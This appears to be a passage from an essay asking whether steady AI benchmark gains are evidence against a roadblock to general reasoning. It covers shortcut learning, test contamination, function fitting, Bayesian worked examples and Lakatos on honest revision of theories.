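Counting is easy to test because a researcher can change one detail of a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered familiar pictures, for example by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo. Leading models knew the normal versions but counted correctly only 17% of the time on average, usually giving the normal number instead. Asking them to check their answers raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The models were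 relying on general knowledge of how such things look, which made them worse at seeing the particular picture, whereas Bar-Hillel worried that machines would have too little general knowledge.

*Thinking in Space* (Jihan Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding of spatial relations with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor rooms, such as which of two objects is closer to the door or how to get from the bed to the window. People scored 79% and the best model 45%. Later that year, an overlapping group trained a model on 590,000 such questions, and its score rose by about 30 points. The model still did poorly on a new test with much longer videos, and the group concluded that scale alone would not be enough.

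Progress has been fastest on diagrams. CharXiv, a benchmark from 2024, asks questions about charts in scientific papers. On the questions that require reasoning, people scored 80.5% and GPT-4o scored 47.1%. In November 2025 Google reported 81.4% for its Gemini 3 Pro. Though self-reported, this score suggests that the gap with people closed in about eighteen months.

The same model did much worse on pictures that are hard to put into words. *BabyVision* (January 2026) has 388 puzzles of a kind that small children can solve, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. Adults averaged 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 49.7%, which is lower than six-year-olds scored. Newer models have probably improved. The contrast with CharXiv is still informative, because charts have labels and numbers that a language model can reason about as text, while a tangled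 line does not. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

### Where progress was steady

Of the four fields, only image labelling improved steadily, and only from 2012 to 2017, when the error rate fell by 16% to 47% every year. Speech recognition slowed for years between two fast periods, and retrieval scores were flat for a decade. Translation had a promising demonstration in 1954, disappointing results for decades, and rapid gains after 2014. Premise 1 is true of all four fields if it means only that scores are much higher than they were 25 years ago.

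When a method stalled, researchers usually replaced it with another learned model, which learned something people had previously fixed by hand, and no field went back to rules. In translation, counts from parallel texts replaced hand-written rules, and neural networks then replaced the short phrases and word sequences that had limited the counts. In image understanding, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. In retrieval, a network that had learned related meanings from ordinary text replaced exact word matching.

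Some of the replacements had also existed long before they succeeded. The image recognition design that won in 2012 was already over twenty years old and had mainly needed more data and faster hardware. An observer who saw progress slow in 2011 might have mistaken the slowdown for a limit on learning from pictures.

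## Whether success at these tasks requires general reasoning

Even if scores had risen steadily in all four fields, the argument from steady gains would need its second premise, that the tasks draw on the ability critics think machines can't have. For most critics that ability is general reasoning.

### The first-step fallacy

In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, restated an objection that he credited to Bar-Hillel, a sceptic of machine translation. Dreyfus argued that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting eventual success. A man climbing a hill gets higher with every step, but he shouldn't conclude that he will reach the sky if he keeps going, because he may have overlooked a serious problem further on. Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, because anyone who describes a result as a first step has already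 assumed that the last step is possible.

Bar-Hillel held that, for a single task, going from not doing it at all to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it well. Dreyfus doubted that improvements in existing programs led towards intelligence at all. The ImageNet results are a good answer to Bar-Hillel, since the entrants went from doing one task badly to doing it well. They don't answer Dreyfus, who could accept every figure and still deny that getting better at labelling photographs leads towards intelligence.

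Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, develops Dreyfus's version. She lists the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Her examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Of these, GPT-3 led directly to today's language models, which use the same basic design with more training and owe little to Deep Blue. GPT-3 was therefore at least a step towards much more capable systems, whether or not those systems lead to general intelligence.

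The comparison with climbing works because we know from physics and measurement, independently of any attempt, that climbing can't reach the Moon. Hills have tops, and there is nothing to stand on above them. A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance.

The climbing analogy would need an equivalent of physics to establish a limit on learning systems. The proofs that apply to real tasks mostly concern particular designs, which engineers can change. Dreyfus proposed common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing, as the limit. But he had no independent way to work out how much of it a machine could learn, and models have since learned a lot of it from text. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, thought the field most needed a theory of "cognitive functions", such as the mapping from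 sounds to words. The theory would list these functions, establish how large a network each one needs, and determine whether training can find it. It would show how far learning systems can go, but nobody has such a theory. So the analogy shows that past success doesn't guarantee more, but it doesn't settle whether there is a limit.

Anthony Oettinger of Harvard notes in his preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) that Dreyfus also took the "agonizingly slow progress" of AI as evidence of impenetrable barriers. The argument from steady gains reverses this inference, and anyone who counts slow progress as evidence for a barrier has to count fast progress as at least some evidence against it.

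Some of Dreyfus's claims were about engineering. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply by the computer scientist Seymour Papert, one was that an arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert answered that this was a routine technical question and that the philosophers Dreyfus cited had no bearing on it. In 2024 a robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

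### Shortcuts

A machine can also get the right answers without the ability a test is meant to measure, by relying on a pattern in the test data called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues show this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

1. In every training picture, a star is at the top right or bottom left, and a moon is at the top left or bottom right.
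2. Three different rules would label all these pictures correctly. A network could go by the shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by the position.
3. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, which is how researchers normally test.
4. Geirhos and colleagues then put stars and moons in the other positions too. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the network had learned the position and ignored the shape.

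In an idealised version of the experiment, the three rules would score as follows.

| Rule | Pictures like the training set | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White pixels | 100% | 100% | About 50% |
| Position | 100% | About 50% | 100% |

An ordinary benchmark measures only the scores in the first column, which are perfect for all three rules. The network can't determine from the training pictures which rule people intended. Its design matters too, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, couldn't have used this shortcut.

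Real shortcuts are harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. If 30% of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia and only 2% from another do, recognising the hospital is enough for a fairly good prediction. Animals use shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats seemed to tell apart subtle shades of colour on the walls of a maze, but they were smelling the paint.

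Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a data set much larger doesn't remove its shortcuts, because the same biases are present throughout the data. More varied data can help, though, as CLIP's results on ObjectNet showed.

### What a score has to satisfy

A high score supports a claim about an ability only with further assumptions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out. The more ambitious the claim, the more it requires. For a speech recogniser, the assumptions are roughly as follows.

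1. To claim that it will do equally well on new recordings of the same kind, its developers need test recordings that had no influence on the system, that are a random sample, and that are numerous enough.
2. To extend the claim to other collections of speech, they need similar results on those collections and under other reasonable ways of scoring.
3. To claim that it is good at recognising conversation in general, they also have to argue that the test covers what matters in conversation and that word error rate measures it sensibly.
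4. To claim a hidden ability such as reasoning, they need a theory of what the ability is and how it shows up in behaviour, and test items that sample that behaviour.

ImageNet does fairly well on the first three if the claim is modest. Networks that rank higher on it also rank higher on other image tasks, so it has tracked progress in image classification. But the re-tests with new photographs showed that the error rates themselves don't carry over. The scoring is also odd. A system gets five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as a perfect answer for a miniature schnauzer. If the picture shows the dog sitting on a street, a system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign gets no credit.

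Premise 2 is a claim of the fourth kind, and the older benchmarks can't support it. Nobody has worked out how much reasoning a correct Switchboard transcript takes. The names of tests encourage people to skip this step. Mitchell points out that after machines passed human scores on tests called "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding", headlines announced that machines read better than people. She borrows a remedy that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976 for grand names in programs. A researcher who has called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands.

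Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, goes further and calls it a logical fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. A general method would pass the test, but so might a method that works only on that test. He is right that success proves nothing about the method, but researchers can still learn about it by changing the test, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they moved the moons.

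Roitblat also argues that people do the hard part. He lists the training data, the design of the network, the choice of task and more than a dozen other human contributions, but only one by the machine, which adjusts its parameters. The length of the list doesn't settle much, because that one contribution includes everything the system learns. His stronger claim is that current models can't solve problems that need a new insight unless someone has already published the answer. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Dominoes can't cover it, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing squares have the same colour. A model could repeat this explanation from the web without being able to find one like it. There is some evidence against this claim. In June 2026 Mitchell, herself a sceptic, wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that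 AI systems had helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, though "helped" leaves open who had the insights.

### Contamination of the training data

Language models make the first requirement in the list above hard to meet, because their developers train them on much of the web and the web contains many tests. This is called contamination. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *p* of the others right. Its score is then

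*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

Suppose a model correctly answers every test question it has seen in training and half of the rest. It scores 60% if it has seen a fifth of the questions and 70% if it has seen two fifths. If each new model trains on more of the web, it may have seen more of the questions, so scores can rise even if ability stays the same.

Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Researchers can measure this gap by writing new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models' scores fell by several percentage points or more on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly fell.

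Memorised answers therefore explain part of some models' scores and very little of others'. They explain even less of the earlier results, because the speech recognisers and image networks built up to 2017 trained on fixed datasets kept separate from the test data, and WMT uses new texts for its translation task every year.

### Darwiche on function fitting

Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that the gains were real but argued that researchers had learned something about the tasks from them. Researchers already knew about the power of neural networks to represent functions, which are rules that turn an input into an output, such as pixels into a label. In his view, the new successes showed that some abilities people associate with thought were simple enough to copy by fitting a function to examples, with no explicit model of the world and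 no reasoning about it.

To contrast a function with a model, he describes a balloon that lifts a lever as it fills with air. Someone who repeatedly records the amount of air and the height of the lever can fit a curve that predicts the height well. But they can't use the curve to predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because that requires knowing how the device works.

If Darwiche is right, premise 2 is false for most of these tasks, and researchers "circumvented" the hard problems without solving them. He argues from animals that dogs respond to speech, parrots imitate it, and eagles have better vision than any machine of the time, yet none of them has human intelligence. He adds that the standard for success had dropped. Early researchers measured how far a translation was from perfect, whereas readers of a foreign web page are happy with anything better than nothing. This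 was a fair description of much machine translation in 2017, but it doesn't fit the 2025 systems whose translations annotators preferred to commissioned human ones.

But a system that fits functions may still be reasoning. Darwiche himself says that a function can capture any behaviour, intelligent or not. To be usable, the function must be compact enough to store and easy enough to learn, and for most tasks nobody knows whether it is until someone tries. He asked, for example, whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle-school pupil. In 2019 a system from the Allen Institute for AI correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade exam. He also wondered whether a single learned function could play Go well, since the program AlphaGo combined networks with a search through possible moves. In chess, a network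 that Google DeepMind researchers trained in 2024 on positions evaluated by a conventional chess program reached grandmaster level in fast online games without any search.

Darwiche's supporters can conclude from the chess result that even grandmaster chess takes no reasoning, while his opponents can conclude that fitting functions goes much further than he expected. Anyone who reclassifies each task as mere function fitting once a machine has learned it will never find evidence of machine reasoning, so critics need to say in advance which tasks can't be done by fitting functions.

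### Constantin's survey of 2017

In the same year the mathematician Sarah Constantin compared trends in games, image and speech recognition, translation and other language tasks. She found that deep learning had brought sudden jumps in image and speech recognition. Progress in chess, Go and most language tasks was no faster than the earlier trend, and the translation figures were unclear. She suggested that deep learning might work better on sights and sounds than on symbols and concepts.

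Constantin concluded that nothing in this record indicated that the algorithms of the day would soon lead to general AI. She couldn't find any measurements of how well systems transferred learning between fields. She quoted the researcher Miles Brundage, who had observed that the field was producing general methods for building narrow systems. Researchers could train two copies of the same kind of network, one to label photographs and one to play Atari games, but neither copy could do the other's task.

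Her suggestion about symbols soon looked wrong. Google researchers published the transformer later in 2017, and language became the area where deep learning advanced most. In December, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Her conclusion holds up better, because it was about the evidence available early that year. The evidence then came from separate systems, which is no longer the case.

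### One model for many tasks

The best argument for premise 2 is now that a single model can do many of these tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led WMT's 2025 translation task and solved the small version of LIMIT, also accepts photographs and sound recordings. Another version of Gemini, given more time to reason, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers still train such models mainly to predict text, though they now add images and sound.

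Critics in 2017 could explain each success by something specific to the task. That is harder to do when one model performs many tasks. A rule about where the moon appears in a picture doesn't help translate French, so the same network would have to contain a separate trick for every task. The simpler explanation is that the tasks have a lot in common and the model has learned some of it. If so, the tasks were less separate than Dreyfus and Darwiche supposed.

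The breadth of a model's skills might come from its training data rather than from any general ability. The web contains translations, answered questions, captioned pictures and worked mathematics, so a model that learns to predict all of it might acquire many separate, narrow skills.

Translation shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, it removed web pages that weren't in English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, although nobody had trained it to. Its BLEU score of 11.5 was poor compared with the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired sentences. In 2023 Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster examined the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model that could also translate without being deliberately trained to. They found over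 30 million pairs of translated sentences in at least 44 languages. When they trained smaller models without this bilingual text, translation got substantially worse, although the effect shrank as the models grew.

Two other studies found that accuracy depends on how often something appears in the training data. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to language models whose training text was public. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Someone who knows how to multiply doesn't do much worse with unusual numbers, so these models, which were small by current standards, had not really learned multiplication. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 34 models that match or generate images and text. Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept raised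 performance on it by about the same amount, so models need far more data to learn rare concepts well.

Experiments that change the training directly are better evidence of transfer. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained comparable models with and without program code in their training data. Adding code improved scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, so something the models learned from code was useful elsewhere. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had received extra training for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little in other fields. When the team trained one model on mathematics alone, rewarding correct answers improved its performance in other fields, while training it to copy worked solutions often made that performance worse.

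Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't, and instead showed how to do that kind of calculation, in a formula or a piece of code. The models had taken a method from their training data and applied it to new numbers. Both explanations are partly right about this case, because the breadth came from the data but the models learned something more general than a list of answers.

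The measured transfer is uneven, so it only partly supports premise 2. The speech recognisers that matched the accuracy of professional transcribers in 2016 and 2017 couldn't translate a sentence or answer a question. High scores on transcribing speech or labelling photographs clearly don't require general reasoning. The range of tasks a single model can do is more relevant, because general reasoning means solving many kinds of problems. But it also means solving unfamiliar problems, and the frequency studies give reason to doubt that models do this well.

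### Pinker's objection and uneven ability

Steven Pinker thinks the question is badly posed. In 2022 he argued that "general intelligence", as most people use the term, is a meaningless concept. Definitions such as "smarter than humans in every way" are circular because they don't explain what "smarter" means, and others describe a magical power to solve any problem. He prefers to define intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. On this view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and engineers will keep building better gadgets without ever arriving at a general one. The score that psychologists call general intelligence doesn't help, in his view, because it summarises many separate contributors to how well a brain works, much as horsepower summarises an engine without explaining how a car moves.

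If there is no such thing as general intelligence, as Pinker argues, then AI can neither progress towards it nor be blocked from reaching it, so his objection applies to the critics as much as the optimists. The objection is also weaker if general intelligence is defined modestly, as the ability to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. Systems can have this ability to different degrees, and researchers can test it without supposing that any system could solve everything. Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show that it could imitate them. Within months, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people began using language models for all three.

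Mitchell argued in 2026 that the models' abilities are uneven, or "jagged". We can usually expect a person who is good at one kind of problem to be good at similar ones, but she holds that we can't expect this of AI. Her example in The Yale Review comes from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the problems included irrelevant details like this. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but Mitchell maintains that strange failures have continued as models improved.

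In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the benchmark scores of about 80 language models. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, so a model that did better on one benchmark usually did better on the others. This seems to contradict her, but it is compatible with unevenness inside each model. More data and computing power improve most scores together, but the resulting model may still fail on one wording of a problem and succeed on another.

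Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a model of the world. In 2025 he said that such models "generalize dramatically worse than people". These views are consistent, because a model can learn a lot about the world and still apply that knowledge badly to new cases. To find out whether this weakness is shrinking, researchers have to compare models' results on familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty, as Zhang's team did for school arithmetic, or use puzzles designed to be new, such as those in ARC-AGI.

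## How much steady gains should lower belief in a roadblock

The third premise of the argument from steady gains is that scores would probably have stalled if a roadblock were real. How much the gains should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if there were a roadblock. A critic who called improvement in speech recognition impossible should revise their view much more than one who always expected it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate the size of the change.

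### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

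The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using US deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of that year died during it, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were about 1 to 114. People aged 75 or older made up 57% of those who died and only 5.6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8%. Death is still unlikely despite this strong evidence because it was so unlikely to begin with.

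Rising scores are evidence against a roadblock only if they are more probable without one than with one. If they are equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even impressive gains should leave belief in a roadblock unchanged.

### An easy test and a hard one

The probabilities from here on are invented unless a source is named. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a roadblock to general reasoning exists, and then sees speech recognition improve for years. They think this improvement was 95% likely if there is no roadblock and 80% likely if there is one, because transcription may not need much reasoning. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.84. The odds of a roadblock fall from 1 to 0.84, and the probability from 50% to 46%.

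A stall would have changed belief in a roadblock more than steady gains did. The probability of a stall is 20% with a roadblock and 5% without one, so a stall would have raised belief to 80%. But 5% is probably too low, because retrieval scores stayed flat for a decade before a new method raised them. If the probability without a roadblock is instead 15%, a stall raises belief only to 57%, and continued gains lower it only to 48%.

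Suppose a critic names a test in advance and says that passing it requires the very ability the roadblock rules out. The critic gives machines a 5% chance of passing if the roadblock is real, while someone who doubts the roadblock gives them 60%. If a machine passes, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.6, or one twelfth, and belief in the roadblock falls from 50% to about 8%. If machines fail, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.4, and belief rises from 50% to about 70%.

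Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms of the odds, so that pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. On that scale, one pass on the named test weighs as much as 14 or 15 independent results like the one in speech recognition. The machine succeeded in both cases, but the pass counts for more almost entirely because the critic had predicted only a 5% chance of it.

A critic who makes no prediction avoids the risk but also gives up the reward. In the example, belief in a roadblock has a 32.5% chance of falling to 8% and a 67.5% chance of rising to 70%, which average out to the original 50%. The average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the starting belief, so if no success could lower someone's belief in a roadblock, no failure can raise it either.

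### A roadblock somewhere on the scale

Many critics don't name a test. They think a roadblock lies somewhere ahead, but don't claim to know where. To see how gains affect that belief, suppose all tasks lie on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 100, where 100 is full general reasoning. Suppose also that a roadblock exists with 60% probability and, if it exists, is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Systems then progress to 50 without stalling.

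1. If there is a roadblock, it had a 50% chance of lying below 50, where it would have caused a stall. The probability of no stall is therefore 0.5.
2. If there is no roadblock, the probability of no stall is 1.
3. The old odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 0.5 gives new odds of 0.75.
4. The new probability is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

After progress to any point *x*, the same steps give

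P(roadblock) = 0.6(1 − *x*/100) / [0.6(1 − *x*/100) + 0.4].

The result shrinks as *x* grows, but it is above zero for every *x* below 100. Progress to 50 rules out a roadblock at 30, but there could still be one further along.

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* makes the algebra easier to follow. It concerns a document that may or may not be in a desk, and it treats "not in the desk" as extra drawers that nobody can open. The same method gives 100 equally likely drawers here, 60 for positions on the scale and 40 locked ones for "no roadblock". Progress to 50 is equivalent to opening 30 drawers and finding them empty. Of the 70 still closed, 30 are for positions on the scale, so the probability of a roadblock is now 30/70, or 43%.

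Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, study the same problem with a late-night bus. A tourist knows that 60% of routes are still running and that a running bus will come at some point in the next half-hour. After 15 minutes without a bus, the chance that it will come at all has fallen to 43%. But the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%, because it has fewer minutes left to arrive. The same happens on the difficulty scale. The chance of hitting a roadblock within the next ten points is 6% at the start, and rises to 9% at 50 and 12% at 80 if none has appeared by then. Steady gains therefore make a roadblock less likely overall, but more likely in the next stretch.

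Falk and colleagues also discuss Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and smashes them one after another. Because he starts at 100%, he can't come to doubt it, however many busts turn out to be empty. Likewise, gains can't change the belief of a critic who is certain there is a roadblock or an optimist who is certain there is none.

The even spread is a strong assumption. Some critics expect trouble early, and others expect it only near the top, where the hardest reasoning is. The table compares the even spread with two others, each of which puts 90% of the probability in one fifth of the scale and spreads the rest evenly over the other four fifths. Belief in a roadblock starts at 60% in every column.

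| Progress without a stall | Mostly in the bottom fifth | Evenly spread | Mostly in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 53% | 59% |
| 50 | 9% | 43% | 58% |
| 80 | 4% | 23% | 57% |
| 90 | 2% | 13% | 40% |

Someone who places the roadblock near the top can watch machines get four fifths of the way and hardly change their mind. This is consistent, but their claim is much weaker, because it concedes that machines will probably do most of what people do before getting stuck. A critic who expected trouble early can't move the roadblock near the top after the gains come in and still claim to have been right.

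Nobody knows how long the scale is, either. If it ran to 500 instead of 100, progress to 50 would lower the evenly spread belief only to 57%. If people discover more of the distance as they cover it, as Second Thoughts argued, the scale should be lengthened as they advance, which would offset part of the apparent progress. But this is also a claim about how much work remains, and a critic who lengthens the scale after every success needs a reason other than the success.

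### Chosen tasks and missing failures

All these examples treat the tasks as randomly chosen. If researchers all pick tasks that suit their methods, as Winston and Church complained, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief that started at 50% stays there.

Selection can also make machines look worse than they are. Researchers replace nearly saturated benchmarks with harder ones, such as BRIGHT in retrieval, so the tests people discuss tend to be those that systems still fail. Calling a task impossible can also draw talented people to it. In 2017, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he expected any task named at a public discussion that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had attended to be solved sooner as a result.

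The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* also stresses that the choice of tasks matters. It treats ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as a fair test. A high score would show incremental progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several more years of low scores would show that progress was slow or absent. The essay adds that even a score of 100% would not show that a system is AGI.

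Unpublished failures distort the record too. Suppose teams try a method on 20 tasks, and it works on 16 if there is no roadblock and on 8 if there is one. If they publish only their successes, someone who reads five of the papers will see five successes in either case. Readers could tell the two cases apart if they knew the number of attempts, but journals rarely report it. Open contests distort the record less because the organisers score every entry.

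Publishing the failures would help only a little. *The Unpredictability Conundrum* (Recht, 2025) examines what it would take to show that something cannot be predicted from a given dataset. Competitions have often shown that something can be predicted, but a failed attempt always leaves other settings and variants of the method untried, and a team can explore only so many before the conference deadline. Anyone who dislikes the result can also blame the comparison or the team's lack of skill. If 90% of first attempts fail when there is a roadblock and 60% fail when there isn't, one failure raises belief in a roadblock from 50% to only 60%.

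### Four fields that share a method

The likelihood ratios for gains in retrieval, speech, translation and image recognition can be multiplied only if success in one field makes success in another no more likely, both in a world with a roadblock and in a world without one. If that condition held and each gain had the likelihood ratio from the speech example, the four together would lower belief in a roadblock from 50% to 33%.

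The four fields don't meet this condition, because deep networks overtook the older methods in all of them. Once the networks had succeeded in speech and images, forecasters would have expected them to work in the other fields, whether or not they believed in a roadblock. Suppose that, once speech has improved, the probability of gains in each of the other three fields is 97% if there is a roadblock and 98% if there isn't. Gains in all three then lower belief in a roadblock from 46% to 45%, which is still far above 33%.

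Second Thoughts compares AI's steady gains to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments. We are impressed, but we don't ask whether the player will soon be beating cyclists in the Tour de France. Second Thoughts argues that the tasks models were mastering in 2023 were alike in that a new employee could do them in the first five minutes on the job and none required long, repeated revision. That description was fair at the time, but it fits less well now. Amodei reports that strong engineers hand over almost all their coding to models, and programming often takes long stretches of revision.

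The tennis comparison leaves out the shared method, which is evidence in its own right. The breadth of the progress is what impressed Karnofsky in 2016. Someone who believed that each ability needs its own specially designed mechanism would have thought it unlikely that one kind of network would win in all four fields. The gains are therefore strong evidence against a roadblock that comes from a need for specialised machinery, but much weaker evidence against one that lies outside all four fields.

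### Mowshowitz on what a solved task teaches

In the same 2017 essay, Mowshowitz replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident machines couldn't do within two years. Mowshowitz agreed that the field's leading figures had given no good reasons for thinking AGI far away. But he defended people whose long-term forecasts barely move when a machine does something new. He argued that, on several reasonable views, a solved task is better evidence of how hard the task was than of how fast machine learning is advancing. For example, when programs mastered Go and two-player poker, people could conclude that such well-defined games were easier than they had thought.

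Bayes' rule shows when this is right. For example, two people might each be 90% sure that Go requires an ability that the supposed roadblock would block. One is undecided and gives the roadblock a 50% chance of existing, while the other is a convinced critic and gives it 95%. A machine then masters Go, which rules out the possibility that the roadblock exists and Go requires the blocked ability. For simplicity, the example assumes that success was equally probable under all the other combinations, and that the two questions were independent beforehand.

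The critic had given a probability of 85.5% to the combination that was ruled out. That leaves 9.5% for a roadblock on an ability that Go doesn't need, 4.5% for Go needing the ability but no roadblock, and 0.5% for neither. Dividing each by their sum of 14.5% gives the critic's new beliefs. The same steps work for the undecided person.

| | Undecided, before | Undecided, after | Critic, before | Critic, after |
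|---|---|---|---|---|
| A roadblock exists | 50% | 9% | 95% | 66% |
| Go needs the blocked ability | 90% | 82% | 90% | 31% |

The undecided person mostly revises their belief about the roadblock, while the critic mostly revises their belief about what Go requires. Mowshowitz's point is therefore sound for people who were surer of the roadblock than of what the task required. Even so, the critic's belief in the roadblock drops by 29 points, which is too much to ignore. Mowshowitz thought people should revise their estimates of progress somewhat, though perhaps not much.

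A critic can reasonably explain one surprise by saying that the task turned out to be easy, but this explanation is harder to give a second time. If the critic is just as sure that a new, unrelated task needs the ability, and a machine masters that too, belief in the roadblock falls from 66% to 16%. If they are only 50% sure, it falls to 49%. But a critic that unsure about which tasks need the ability can't treat a machine's failure at one of them as strong evidence for the roadblock either. The same applies to a critic who explains every success by saying the task was easy, because they are admitting that they can't tell which tasks are hard.

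### Honest revision and evasion

Critics do sometimes learn from a surprise, and may end up with a better view. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell this from making excuses, which was to judge a series of theories over time instead of a single theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that such a series has a "hard core" of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos did not object to protecting the core. For example, when a planet strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, it made sense to look for an unseen body pulling on it before giving up the laws.

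Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Newton's theory gained acceptance partly because Halley could use it to predict, decades in advance, when and where a comet would return. Defenders of a theory can also evade a contradiction by changing what the words mean, which Lakatos calls "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation".

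For a critic of AI, the hard core might be that systems trained on data cannot reason generally, and the belt would include claims about which tasks need such reasoning. If a machine passes a test of logic puzzles, the critic could say that it had seen similar puzzles in training and predict that its score will halve when someone rewrites the puzzles with unfamiliar objects. This is an honest revision because the prediction can fail. A critic who says only that the machine wasn't *really* reasoning has predicted nothing. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to this when they hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough, since a critic could use that claim to explain away any result.

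Suppose that the critic's 50% belief in a roadblock consisted of 40% for a strict version, which gives machines a 5% chance of passing the named test, and 10% for a lenient version, which gives them a 60% chance, the same as if there were no roadblock. After a pass, belief in the strict version falls to 5% and belief in the lenient one rises to 16%, so belief in some roadblock is 21%. That is well above the 8% in the earlier example, which had no lenient version. The critic can justify the higher figure, but not moving the whole 50% to the lenient version after the pass, as if they had held it all along.

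*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from 2026, applies Lakatos's philosophy of science to the complaint that critics of AI keep moving the goalposts. Its example of legitimate movement is the ARC-AGI series. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and built puzzles to measure it. As models caught up with each version, his team released another that tested more abilities, such as exploration and planning in the third. The essay treats each release as a forecast of where machines will fall short, much as astronomers calculated where Neptune should be before anyone had seen it.

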